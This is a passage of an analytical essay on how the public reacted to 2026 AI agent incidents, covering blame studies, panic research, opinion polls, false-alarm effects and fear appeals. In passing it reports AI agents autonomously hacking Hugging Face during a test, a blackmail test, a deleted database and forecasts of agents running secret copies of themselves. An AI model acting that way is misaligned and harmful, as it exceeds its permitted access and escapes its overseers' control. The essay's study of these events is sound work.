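The report is still weak evidence. It gives no group sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell what "sizable" means. The groups were presumably small, as focus groups usually are, and no control group heard the August script without the intrusion. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for instance replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The intrusion came after a section on jobs, privacy and harm to children, which Engagious had placed first to win the audience's trust. Above all, the firm wrote the script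 to build support for regulation, and it measured whether the story persuaded people, not whether it left them with accurate beliefs about the danger.

Listeners in August mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, but the script had brought up science fiction and Hollywood first. Readers of Hugging Face's July notice compared the attack to *Terminator* even though the notice mentioned no films. Their comparison is better evidence that AI agents remind people of film robots.

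The intrusion seems to have changed what the groups thought might happen more than what they wanted the government to do. In July, people already supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Who gets the blame, and how far it spreads

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a scenario similar to the summer's incidents. Fifty people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45, and the AI's causal role at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2. The difference in blame was fairly large, at about two thirds of a standard deviation.

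So people will readily blame a machine even when the story contains no loaded word for what it did. But participants rated only the user and the AI, and the story left out the company that built the AI. Hou and colleagues included the developer, and before reading anything, their participants on average ranked the user as most responsible, the developer second and the AI last. The scenarios were too different for a direct comparison, since most of Hou's involved ordinary mistakes that a user had failed to notice. Still, the contrast gives some support to the critics' advice to name the company, because readers can't easily blame someone the story doesn't mention.

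Other research on blame is mixed. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reviews studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same accident, and others in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. One explanation is that when a machine does harm, people look for a human to blame, and blame the machine if they can't find one.

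Manoli and colleagues then tested whether blame spreads from one AI to others. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant disrupted everyone else's work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally and how likely such assistants in general were to do so.

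The chatbot's misconduct raised the rating of chatbots in general from 2.74 to 3.93. A human assistant's misconduct raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The individual wrongdoers' ratings rose by more, from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human. (The paper's text describes the chatbot's increase as the larger of the two, but these averages show the opposite.)

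In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about AIs or humans in general instead of assistants. Ezal's misconduct still counted against all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not against all humans when Ezal was a person. The researchers call this a double standard in their title and suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than humans.

If the result holds for real incidents, people will distrust other models too, even when a headline names the one responsible. An attack by OpenAI's agents could also reduce trust in Anthropic, much as the Swiss recall hurt French cheesemakers. However, the experiments did not measure trust directly, and they compared deliberate harm with no harm at all, so they can't show how much of the effect depends on apparent intention. Their scenario, in which a chatbot sabotages the office to avoid work, is also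 rather unusual.

Some generalising from one company's incident to other AI agents is sensible, because developers train their models in similar ways. Anthropic's 2025 tests found some willingness to do harm in models from every major provider. A person who trusted all AI agents a little less after July was probably reasoning better than one who concluded that only OpenAI had a problem. Extending that distrust to very different software, such as a spam filter, would be less reasonable.

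### An experiment that would settle the wording dispute

None of these studies tested the word "rogue" in a report of a real incident. An experiment to do so could use four headlines for the same article about the July intrusion:

- OpenAI's agents go rogue and hack Hugging Face during test
- OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face during test
- OpenAI loses control of rogue agents, which hack Hugging Face during test
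- OpenAI loses control of agents, which hack Hugging Face during test

Comparing the first and third headlines with the second and fourth would show the effect of the word. Comparing the first two with the last two would show the effect of making the company the subject. Researchers would assign the headlines at random. Half the readers would see only the headline, and the other half would read the full article. A separate group would read about something unrelated, as a baseline for what people believe without seeing any report.

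The study would need about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing the word separately among headline readers and article readers would take four such groups, or nearly 6,300 people, plus the group that reads about something else. Hou and colleagues had about 360 people on each side, enough for the same chance of detecting a difference about twice as large.

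The most important questions afterwards would test people's grasp of the facts: whether anyone ordered the attack, whether OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and whether the agents tampered with the public models. Researchers would also ask how people divide the blame between OpenAI and its agents, how worried they are and whether they plan to do anything about it. To find out whether the word "rogue" makes a machine seem to have a mind, they could ask how far AI systems can work towards goals and how far they can exercise self-control, two questions from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

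If readers of the "rogue" headlines blamed OpenAI less than readers of the plain headlines did, and more often failed to realise that it had reduced the safeguards, Khlaaf would be right that the word excuses the company. If they blamed OpenAI just as much and were more likely to know that nobody had ordered the attack, the word would have the effect Haggstrom wants. A difference in worry alone would not settle the matter, because readers of the plain headlines might be worrying too little.

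## Whether news of incidents causes panic

Disaster researchers have looked for panic since the 1950s and found very little of it, though people who have to announce bad news often fear starting one. Polls from 2026 also show little sign that the summer's incidents caused a sudden rise in fear. The closest thing to a panic that year was in the Bitcoin market, and it was not about an AI agent.

### What disaster researchers found

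Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist, began studying panic in the early 1950s with a University of Chicago team that interviewed disaster survivors. In 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, which sent researchers to the scenes of floods, earthquakes and explosions soon after they happened. The researchers asked survivors what they had done and whom they had been with. Quarantelli defined panic as flight in which people lose self-control and abandon their ordinary ties to others, and he found few cases of it. People more often tried to work out what was happening, looked for their relatives and helped strangers. He thought people panicked only under special conditions, such as when they believed they were about to be trapped and nobody could help them.

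Lee Clarke, another sociologist, brought this finding to a wider audience in *Panic* (2002), which began with the attack on the World Trade Center. A construction worker on the 34th floor recalled "a mass panic" in the stairwell, but federal investigators later estimated that about 99% of the people below the impact floors survived. That would have been very unlikely if people had fought each other on the stairs. Clarke thought that films and officials kept the idea of mass panic alive.

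The evidence that panic is rare has limits. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, called panic "quite rare at least in the United States". The qualification matters because most of the field studies were American, and *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* advises caution in applying them to other countries. Researchers can also interview only survivors, who may remember themselves as calmer than they were.

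A bigger problem here is that Quarantelli studied people fleeing, and someone reading a story about an AI agent has nowhere to flee. If such stories caused panic, it would probably look more like a bank run, in which each customer has a sensible reason to withdraw money quickly, but together they can ruin a sound bank. We would have to look for it in markets, shops and cancelled accounts, where disaster researchers seldom looked.

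People also tend to decide afterwards whether to call something panic. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, journalists admired people who had run from the wave. A few days later, people in India ran from a wave that never came, and headlines called it panic, although they had run for the same reason.

### Officials who fear panic

If officials wrongly expect panic, they may hold back information that people need. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) used the term "elite panic" for powerful people fearing panic, causing it, or panicking themselves. They drew on many examples, including their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and called their argument "evocative, not definitive". Examples can show that elite panic happens, but not how often.

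In the early weeks of COVID-19, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. People who took his advice were more exposed to the virus than they needed to be. If an AI company delayed a disclosure for the same reason, its users would not know to change their passwords in the meantime.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant looks like a counterexample. On March 30, 1979, two days after the accident began, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant, about 3,400 people, to leave. A survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, which was about 39% of those living there and 42 times the number the governor had advised to go.

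Toddlers would have left with relatives, which explains part of the gap. But even if each person covered by the advice had taken three relatives along, that would account for only 13,600 people, less than a tenth of the total.

Most of the others were reacting to confusing information. On the morning of March 30, NRC staff recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation reading, and the governor told everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Over the weekend, officials worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, then concluded that it could not. In the NRC's survey, most evacuees said the situation seemed dangerous and the information was confusing.

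Almost nobody needed to leave, given how little radiation they received. The NRC put the average dose to people in the area at about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray. But residents couldn't know on March 30 how the accident would end, and for most families leaving meant a few days with relatives or friends. A parent who hears that an area is too dangerous for a four-year-old has a fairly good reason to take a seven-year-old away too. The evacuation was therefore not panic in the sense used here. People were afraid, but they took a precaution that caused them little trouble against a danger that experts had not yet ruled out.

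### The Hawaii missile alert, 2018

In Hawaii the official information was clear but wrong. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, the emergency agency sent an alert to phones across the state, which has about 1.4 million people. The alert warned that a ballistic missile was on its way, told people to take shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. An employee had sent it during an exercise, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

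Videos showed students running across a university campus and a family lowering children into a storm drain. The alert had told people to take shelter, and going underground is a reasonable way to do that, even if the videos look like panic to someone who knows there was no missile.

Researchers at the CDC later analysed 5,880 Twitter posts about the alert. During the 38 minutes, people expressed fear, but they also tried to make sense of the message, passed it on and looked for confirmation. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known what to do and said they no longer trusted the authorities. The posts come only from Twitter users, and people running for shelter were unlikely to be posting.

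People's search for confirmation is arguably more worrying than their running. If a real missile had been coming from North Korea, residents would have had perhaps 15 minutes after the warning, and many would have used part of that time to check whether it was true. The false alert still did harm, because many people believed they were about to die, but they mostly responded reasonably to what the state had told them.

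### Polls before and after July

To find out whether the summer's AI incidents frightened people, we need a poll question asked in the same words before and after July 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked US adults whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac had asked the same question in April 2025 and March 2026.

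Other surveys help show when opinion changed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that people had become more negative over the past year. Semafor reported this result within about a week of OpenAI's admission on July 21, so Gallup had very probably finished its interviews by that date. Between June 16 and July 19, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had also answered in February or March. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

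| View of AI | Before OpenAI's admission | After it |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | No later figure |
| Negative impact on the US over ten years (Annenberg) | 41.9% (February–March), 39.5% (June–July) | No later figure |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | First asked in March | 36% (August), 39% (September) |

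Americans became more negative about AI, but most of the measured change came before news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year to March and was 2 points lower in September.

The headline about a "new high" was based on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on September 20 and had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is more than the 3-point rise. Even if opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. The August poll also came after OpenAI's admission, so comparing the two polls can't show how the admission affected opinion.

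Questions about the speed of AI development give a similar picture. In an AP-NORC poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) on October 8, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% said "too fast" in February, and YouGov (2026) reported 71% in early May. However, Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure". Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%, and AP-NORC's 64% would then look like a large fall. The polls' answer options differ too much to show whether the share held steady or fell.

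YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18–21, points to growing fear, which conflicts with Quinnipiac's result. Both could be right, because Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and people could become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without expecting more trouble at work or at home.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

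Worry about extinction was also common before July, but surprisingly few voters treated AI as an emergency. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of the 27% may have given a quick answer to a strange question.

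Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) is based on interviews with 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1. Comparing people who answered before July 21 with those who answered after might isolate the effect of OpenAI's admission. Researchers would have to check that the two groups were otherwise alike, because the survey used quotas instead of a random sample. All these polls are American, so they don't measure reactions elsewhere.

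### What people did

If the incidents had frightened people away from AI, we would expect fewer people to use it, but a fall in use would be hard to interpret because use was already falling before OpenAI's admission. Between Annenberg's two rounds, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The second round ended two days before the admission, so the admission cannot have caused these changes. A third round with the same people would show whether the decline sped up afterwards.

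Opposition to new local data centres also rose, from 49% to 61%, while people's view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. If opposition were higher still in the autumn, people could easily blame rogue agents, but the rise began before most people had heard of any.

Less is known about whether people take protective steps. Parekh (2026), in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*, described a rumour on November 30 that unreleased research at Anthropic had cracked RSA, a widely used kind of encryption. People online told others to fill water jugs and print their documents. By that evening it was clear that the rumour was false. Sales figures or a survey could show whether many people followed the advice. Even if they did, filling a few jugs of water would be a harmless overreaction rather than a panic.

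### The encryption scare of December 2026

Two days after that rumour, a real discovery caused a much larger reaction. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was alarming AI news with few details, though not an AI agent incident, and the market's response was measurable.

On the evening of December 2, three US government bodies issued a joint statement about the discoveries, and eight technology companies called for a faster move to new encryption standards. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the government statement said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was less reassuring and told his followers on X to assume that the discoveries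 affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to authorise payments. When someone asked whether a common form of RSA had been cracked, Prince replied, "There are things worse than that". He later deleted the reply.

Bitcoin fell 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 the next morning. The cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Prices were still falling when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a statement on December 5 saying that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) reported that Bitcoin had reached a low of about $41,400 and recovered to $44,600 after the statement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) added that the rally was over by mid-afternoon. The statement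 cannot have caused most of the fall, which came before it.

Prince's posts probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much because the government warnings came out the same evening. Four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for about 17 years also moved 200 bitcoins, which some people took as a sign of hacking. *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (Roberts, 2026) explained that the coins went to a more modern wallet, so the owner was more likely trying to protect them.

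Borrowing made the fall steeper. When a trader has bought cryptocurrency with borrowed money and the price drops far enough, the exchange automatically sells the holding, whether or not the trader is afraid, and the sale pushes the price down further. Exchanges closed more than $2 billion of such positions in the first wave.

Bitcoin had also been falling for months. In *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, Sabin (2026) put its loss since September 4 at more than 40%. At that weekend's prices, this implies it had started above about $70,000 and lost more than $10,000 before Prince posted anything. Over the week, Bitcoin fell by about 25% and an index of major cryptocurrencies by about 22%. Researchers often isolate the effect of news by comparing the affected asset with similar ones, but the rest of the index is a poor comparison because many other cryptocurrencies use similar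 cryptography and the same news could hurt them too.

Even if fear caused the whole fall, selling was not necessarily panic. If an attack on Bitcoin's cryptography would make the currency worthless, an investor whose estimate of the chance of such an attack rises from zero to 14% should value a bitcoin 14% lower. That estimate may have been too pessimistic, because there was no public evidence that anyone could break Bitcoin's cryptography. But the government and the companies had not named the affected algorithms, and Prince, who had been briefed, had told people to assume the worst. As at Three Mile Island, people were choosing between conflicting statements from those who knew more than they did.

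This episode fits Clarke and Chess's idea that elites can cause panic better than the idea that elites withhold information because they fear panic. The companies had a good reason to keep the details secret, since attackers could use them. But they could have agreed in advance with everyone they briefed on what to say about Bitcoin, even if only that they could not comment. Prince softened his message within hours, telling people they were "not doomed", but traders had already read the earlier posts.

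### Fear without a crowd

Research finds that crowds rarely panic, but fear can do harm without panic. For example, frightened voters can press a government into passing a bad law. Accidents with high signal value seem especially likely to have this effect.

Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident is a possible example. The government closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and set dates for closing the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha modelled which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution by increasing the use of fossil fuels. This is the right sort of evidence because it compares what the policy did with what would probably have happened without it. It does not settle whether the policy was wrong, since supporters were also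 concerned about nuclear waste and the risk of a rare disaster.

Popular support for AI regulation is not by itself evidence of distortion. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported from the same poll that 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. But most people already wanted more regulation before the summer. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

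The incidents could still have changed which laws politicians proposed first. Members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down AI models within two days of OpenAI's admission, and Klonick argued that the bill addressed the wrong problem. The timing alone doesn't show that fear distorted the bill. One sign of distortion would be if lawmakers had dropped a measure they preferred before July in favor of a shutdown rule that would have prevented fewer incidents at the same cost.

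An experiment could test whether public support for the bill comes from mistaken fear. Researchers would ask a random half of a sample whether they supported the bill. The other half would answer the same question after reading an accurate account of the July attack, including what the agents did not damage and which safeguards OpenAI had reduced. If support were much lower among those who had read the account, mistaken fear would be sustaining support for the bill. If support were about the same or higher, the public would want the law even when they knew the facts.

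## Whether repeated disclosures make people stop listening

People can become complacent about AI incidents even if they don't panic, and they had many chances to get used to them in 2026. In July, Rowe (2026) reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* that OpenAI expected such attacks "to become more commonplace". Within about two months, Anthropic, the UK institute, Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own, and by late September investigators were working through tens of thousands of episodes.

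People might stop listening because earlier alarms proved false, because the news has become repetitive, or because it frightens them and they can do nothing about it. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better advice would help people who feel helpless, for example, but do little for people who no longer believe the warnings.

### False alarms

Tornado warnings can be used to look for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond to a real warning. No tornado follows about three quarters of US warnings, but this share, the false-alarm ratio, varies across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other influences such as each tornado's strength. They estimated that where the ratio was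 one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more.

That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that increase deaths. Surveys of residents conflict. In one, people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to respond to warnings, although the ratio did not predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, in which the county's ratio predicted neither people's impressions of false alarms nor whether they took shelter.

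Research on hurricanes also gives little support for the effect. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after Hurricane Fran in September 1996. Two months before Fran, officials had ordered an evacuation for Hurricane Bertha, and many people in South Carolina came to regard that evacuation as unnecessary. That view had little influence on whether they left for Fran.

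In some places, people clearly did stop responding to alarms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State where the evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The siren gives her no other way to tell, because it sounds the same whether the dam or a circuit has failed.

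Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked 354 students to decide, over a long series of winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a freeze cost much more. Some students had a decision aid that recommended salting when the probability of freezing passed a threshold. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, students followed the advice less when it included nine more false alarms, for a total of 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations (68%).

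The effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the number of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Showing students the probability of freezing did improve compliance significantly, and it led to better decisions. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who saw probabilities kept more trust in the forecasts after errors, probably because a mild night does not disprove a forecast of a 30% chance of frost.

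*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players weighed the cost of protection against a possible loss. Probabilities persuaded more players to protect themselves than flat recommendations did, because the recommendations' false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation, without giving the figures, could replace them.

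False alarms can still affect people when forecasts are given as probabilities. *Weathering Climate Change* reports a field experiment in which farmers played a game using probabilistic forecasts. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

A sensible warning system may produce many false alarms. In the earlier invented example, better isolation of test systems was worth its cost at any yearly chance of an attack above 0.5%. Just above that threshold, about 199 in 200 warnings would be followed by a year without an attack, and acting on all of them would still be worthwhile. People who judged the warnings only by how often an attack followed would stop heeding them at a much lower rate of false alarms.

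Most of the disclosures of summer 2026 described attacks that had already happened, so they could not be false alarms in the way a weather warning can. The main corrections also tended to make the incidents look worse. The cry-wolf problem applies more to headlines that present tests as real events, and to forecasts. For example, if Cotra's forecast about agents running secret copies of themselves has not come true by early 2027, some people will remember it as a false alarm.

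Bitcoin's price fell sharply only two days after the false rumour about RSA encryption, so traders had evidently not learned from it to ignore the subject. This is only one case, and many of the people who sold may never have heard the rumour.

### Repetition without false alarms

People may also start to ignore accurate warnings that arrive too often. The closest comparison is with data breach notices, which many Americans now receive regularly. In a 2016 survey of 2,038 adults by the research organisation RAND, 26% remembered receiving one in the previous year. Of those offered free credit monitoring, 62% said they had accepted it.

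Far fewer people change their passwords. Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Apu Kapadia (2020) examined records from the home computers of 249 volunteers instead of relying on what people remembered or were willing to admit. Of the 63 volunteers who had an account on a breached site, 21 changed their password there, only about eight of them within three months of the announcement.

A low response is a sign of fatigue only if people used to respond more. Some of the 42 who kept their old passwords may never have seen the announcement. In a 2021 study led by Peter Mayer and Yixin Zou, participants looked up breaches that had exposed their email addresses and had not known about 74% of them.

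The evidence on computer security warnings is better because researchers have measured the same people repeatedly. In a 2018 paper, Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to show that people's attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, though it recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment with warnings about phone apps, people heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

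Habituation has limits, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by two web browsers in 2013. Firefox users clicked past only 7% of malware warnings, while Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, so the cry-wolf effect may explain part of the gap. People can evidently keep heeding a familiar warning if it is usually right and its advice is easy to follow.

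These findings apply only in part to AI incidents. A browser warning interrupts someone about to take a risk and requires a response. Someone who reads about an attack on a company they have never used can move on without being complacent, because there was nothing for them to do. AI disclosures have also come days or weeks apart, which gives readers' attention time to recover.

The comparison with data breaches is much closer for people directly affected by an incident. *The AI Narrative Has Shifted* (Battelle, 2026) links to an October 1 Reuters report that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to activity by its agents. Those groups were in much the same position as customers after a data breach, and some may not have acted on the alert.

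Research on habituation also points to a problem with the fixed form discussed earlier, since notices that look alike are easier to ignore. A company could keep the questions in the same order but begin each notice with the most important fact about that incident, so readers can see how it differs from the last one. For example, a notice could open with "An agent deleted customer records" instead of "Update on an evaluation incident."

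### Fear without a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes lead people to protect themselves and sometimes to look away. According to the model, people who receive a warning make two judgements, one after the other.

People first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. A Hugging Face user with no private data might ignore a disclosure for this reason.

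If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Information that helps them judge this is called efficacy information. People who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, for example by replacing their access tokens. Those who think they can't try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation. Witte called the first response danger control and the second fear control.

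Witte and colleagues later turned the theory into a short questionnaire, which scores people's answers about efficacy and threat and subtracts one from the other:

balance = efficacy score − threat score

An efficacy score higher than the threat score predicts action, and a lower one predicts avoidance. A more frightening message can therefore backfire if it raises the threat score but not the efficacy score.

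Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support parts of this. Witte and Allen (2000) found that stronger fear appeals had small positive effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (correlations of about 0.1 to 0.15). Messages that combined strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, and those that combined strong fear with low efficacy provoked the most defensive reactions.

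Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message included efficacy information and 0.21 when it did not. The typical person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 67% of the comparison group if the message included this information, and higher than about 58% if it did not. Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people need to take only once, so they should suit advice such as replacing a token.

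So efficacy information roughly doubled the effect, but frightening people without it still helped slightly on average, which counts against the theory's prediction that such messages backfire. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) were more pessimistic. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, not just what they intended to do. Very few studies qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Both reviews give a company reason to include advice, although they disagree about messages without it.

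Most of this research is about health, where people can usually act to protect themselves. But what a reader can do about an AI incident depends heavily on who the reader is.

| Reader | What they can do | How well it is likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Replace passwords or tokens when an affected company advises it, and keep any agent away from accounts it doesn't need | Well, for the reader's own data. It does nothing to prevent another attack on a company |
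| Citizen, as a voter | Ask a representative to support a specific measure | Uncertain, and one person has little influence |
| Business user | Tell agents which systems are off limits, restrict their access, and keep backups that they cannot reach | Fairly well. In Anthropic's restarts of one attack, an explicit prohibition stopped the model from acting on the real company's system |
| Legislator | Require reports of near misses, and independent audits of companies' internal tests | Plausibly well, but nobody has tested such rules on AI agents for long |

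The theory therefore predicts more avoidance among citizens than among businesses. Some businesses acted after the July intrusion. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* reported that Nvidia and 36 other technology companies had started a joint security initiative, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This shows only that companies with security staff and a commercial interest could find a way to respond.

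Citizens have to rely more on other people's actions, and some doubt that those actions will work. In Engagious' August focus groups, liberals liked the proposed rules, but some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In Witte's terms, these are doubts about response efficacy, and a message could address them by explaining who would enforce a rule and what would happen to a company that broke it.

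Fear control might also explain why so few voters in the survey Jain described treated AI as a top issue, although over a quarter expected it to cause human extinction. A simpler explanation is that many voters were more worried about something else, such as the cost of living. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask people whether they thought anything could be done about the risk.

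### People who never heard

People who have stopped caring about incidents and people who never heard of them would look the same in many statistics. The share of the public who take a precaution depends on both awareness and response:

share who act = share who heard × share of those who act

In a hypothetical example, 40% of an affected group hear about one incident and 30% of those people act, so 12% of the group acts. After a later incident, only 6% act. One possible explanation is that only 20% heard and 30% of those acted, which would mean the notice reached too few people. Another is that 40% heard but only 15% of those acted, which would mean people were responding less. Sending more notices would help in the first case but might make matters worse in the second.

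The evidence from 2026 supports low awareness more than fatigue. Many participants in Engagious' August focus groups were horrified by the Hugging Face intrusion, which most had not heard of before. People numbed by repeated disclosures would have been less likely to react that way. But this was a single round, and nobody asked the same people again after a fifth or sixth incident.

Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) shows how easily a survey can understate the number of people who haven't heard of an incident. In March and April, the firm asked 1,087 US adults how they felt about an AI scandal for which many of them blamed Elon Musk. Outrage was the most common response, at 34%, and 13% said they hadn't heard of the incident. But the 13% is best treated as a minimum, because the question was about feelings and some respondents probably reacted to the description without mentioning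 that it was news to them.

A busy year of AI news does not seem to have made people feel better informed. In April 2025, 47% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. In March 2026, 45% said so, although the blackmail test, Replit's deleted database and Anthropic's espionage report had all made headlines in between.

How well search data measure fatigue depends on the search term. In October, Cawley (2026) reported in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* that American searches for "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI, had tripled while interest in "AI" was decreasing. The decrease is weak evidence of fatigue, because people search for "AI" when they want a chatbot or help with homework, and some may have switched to the new term. Weekly searches for "Hugging Face hack" or "Anthropic agents"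 would be a better guide to interest in the incidents.

Press coverage did not fade steadily after July. Axios gave Meta's admission half a sentence in August, which suggests that such events were becoming routine. But on September 12 Hindustan Times published *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026), with a summary that placed the alarm "inside the office and around the dinner table". In October Battelle wrote that the story was "building toward a frenzied crescendo". Both are impressions of technology journalists, who notice AI news more than most people do. Still, fatigue should have made editors less willing to run the story by then, and they were evidently still running it.

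Polls of general concern can't show whether repeated disclosures make people stop listening. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm hardly moved between March and September, which might mean that people had stopped paying attention, that they had never heard of the incidents, or that the incidents had confirmed what they already thought. National averages may also hide differences between groups. In September, 53% of Democrats told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. If Republicans were losing interest while Democrats grew more alarmed, the average might not change.

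### Data that would settle the question

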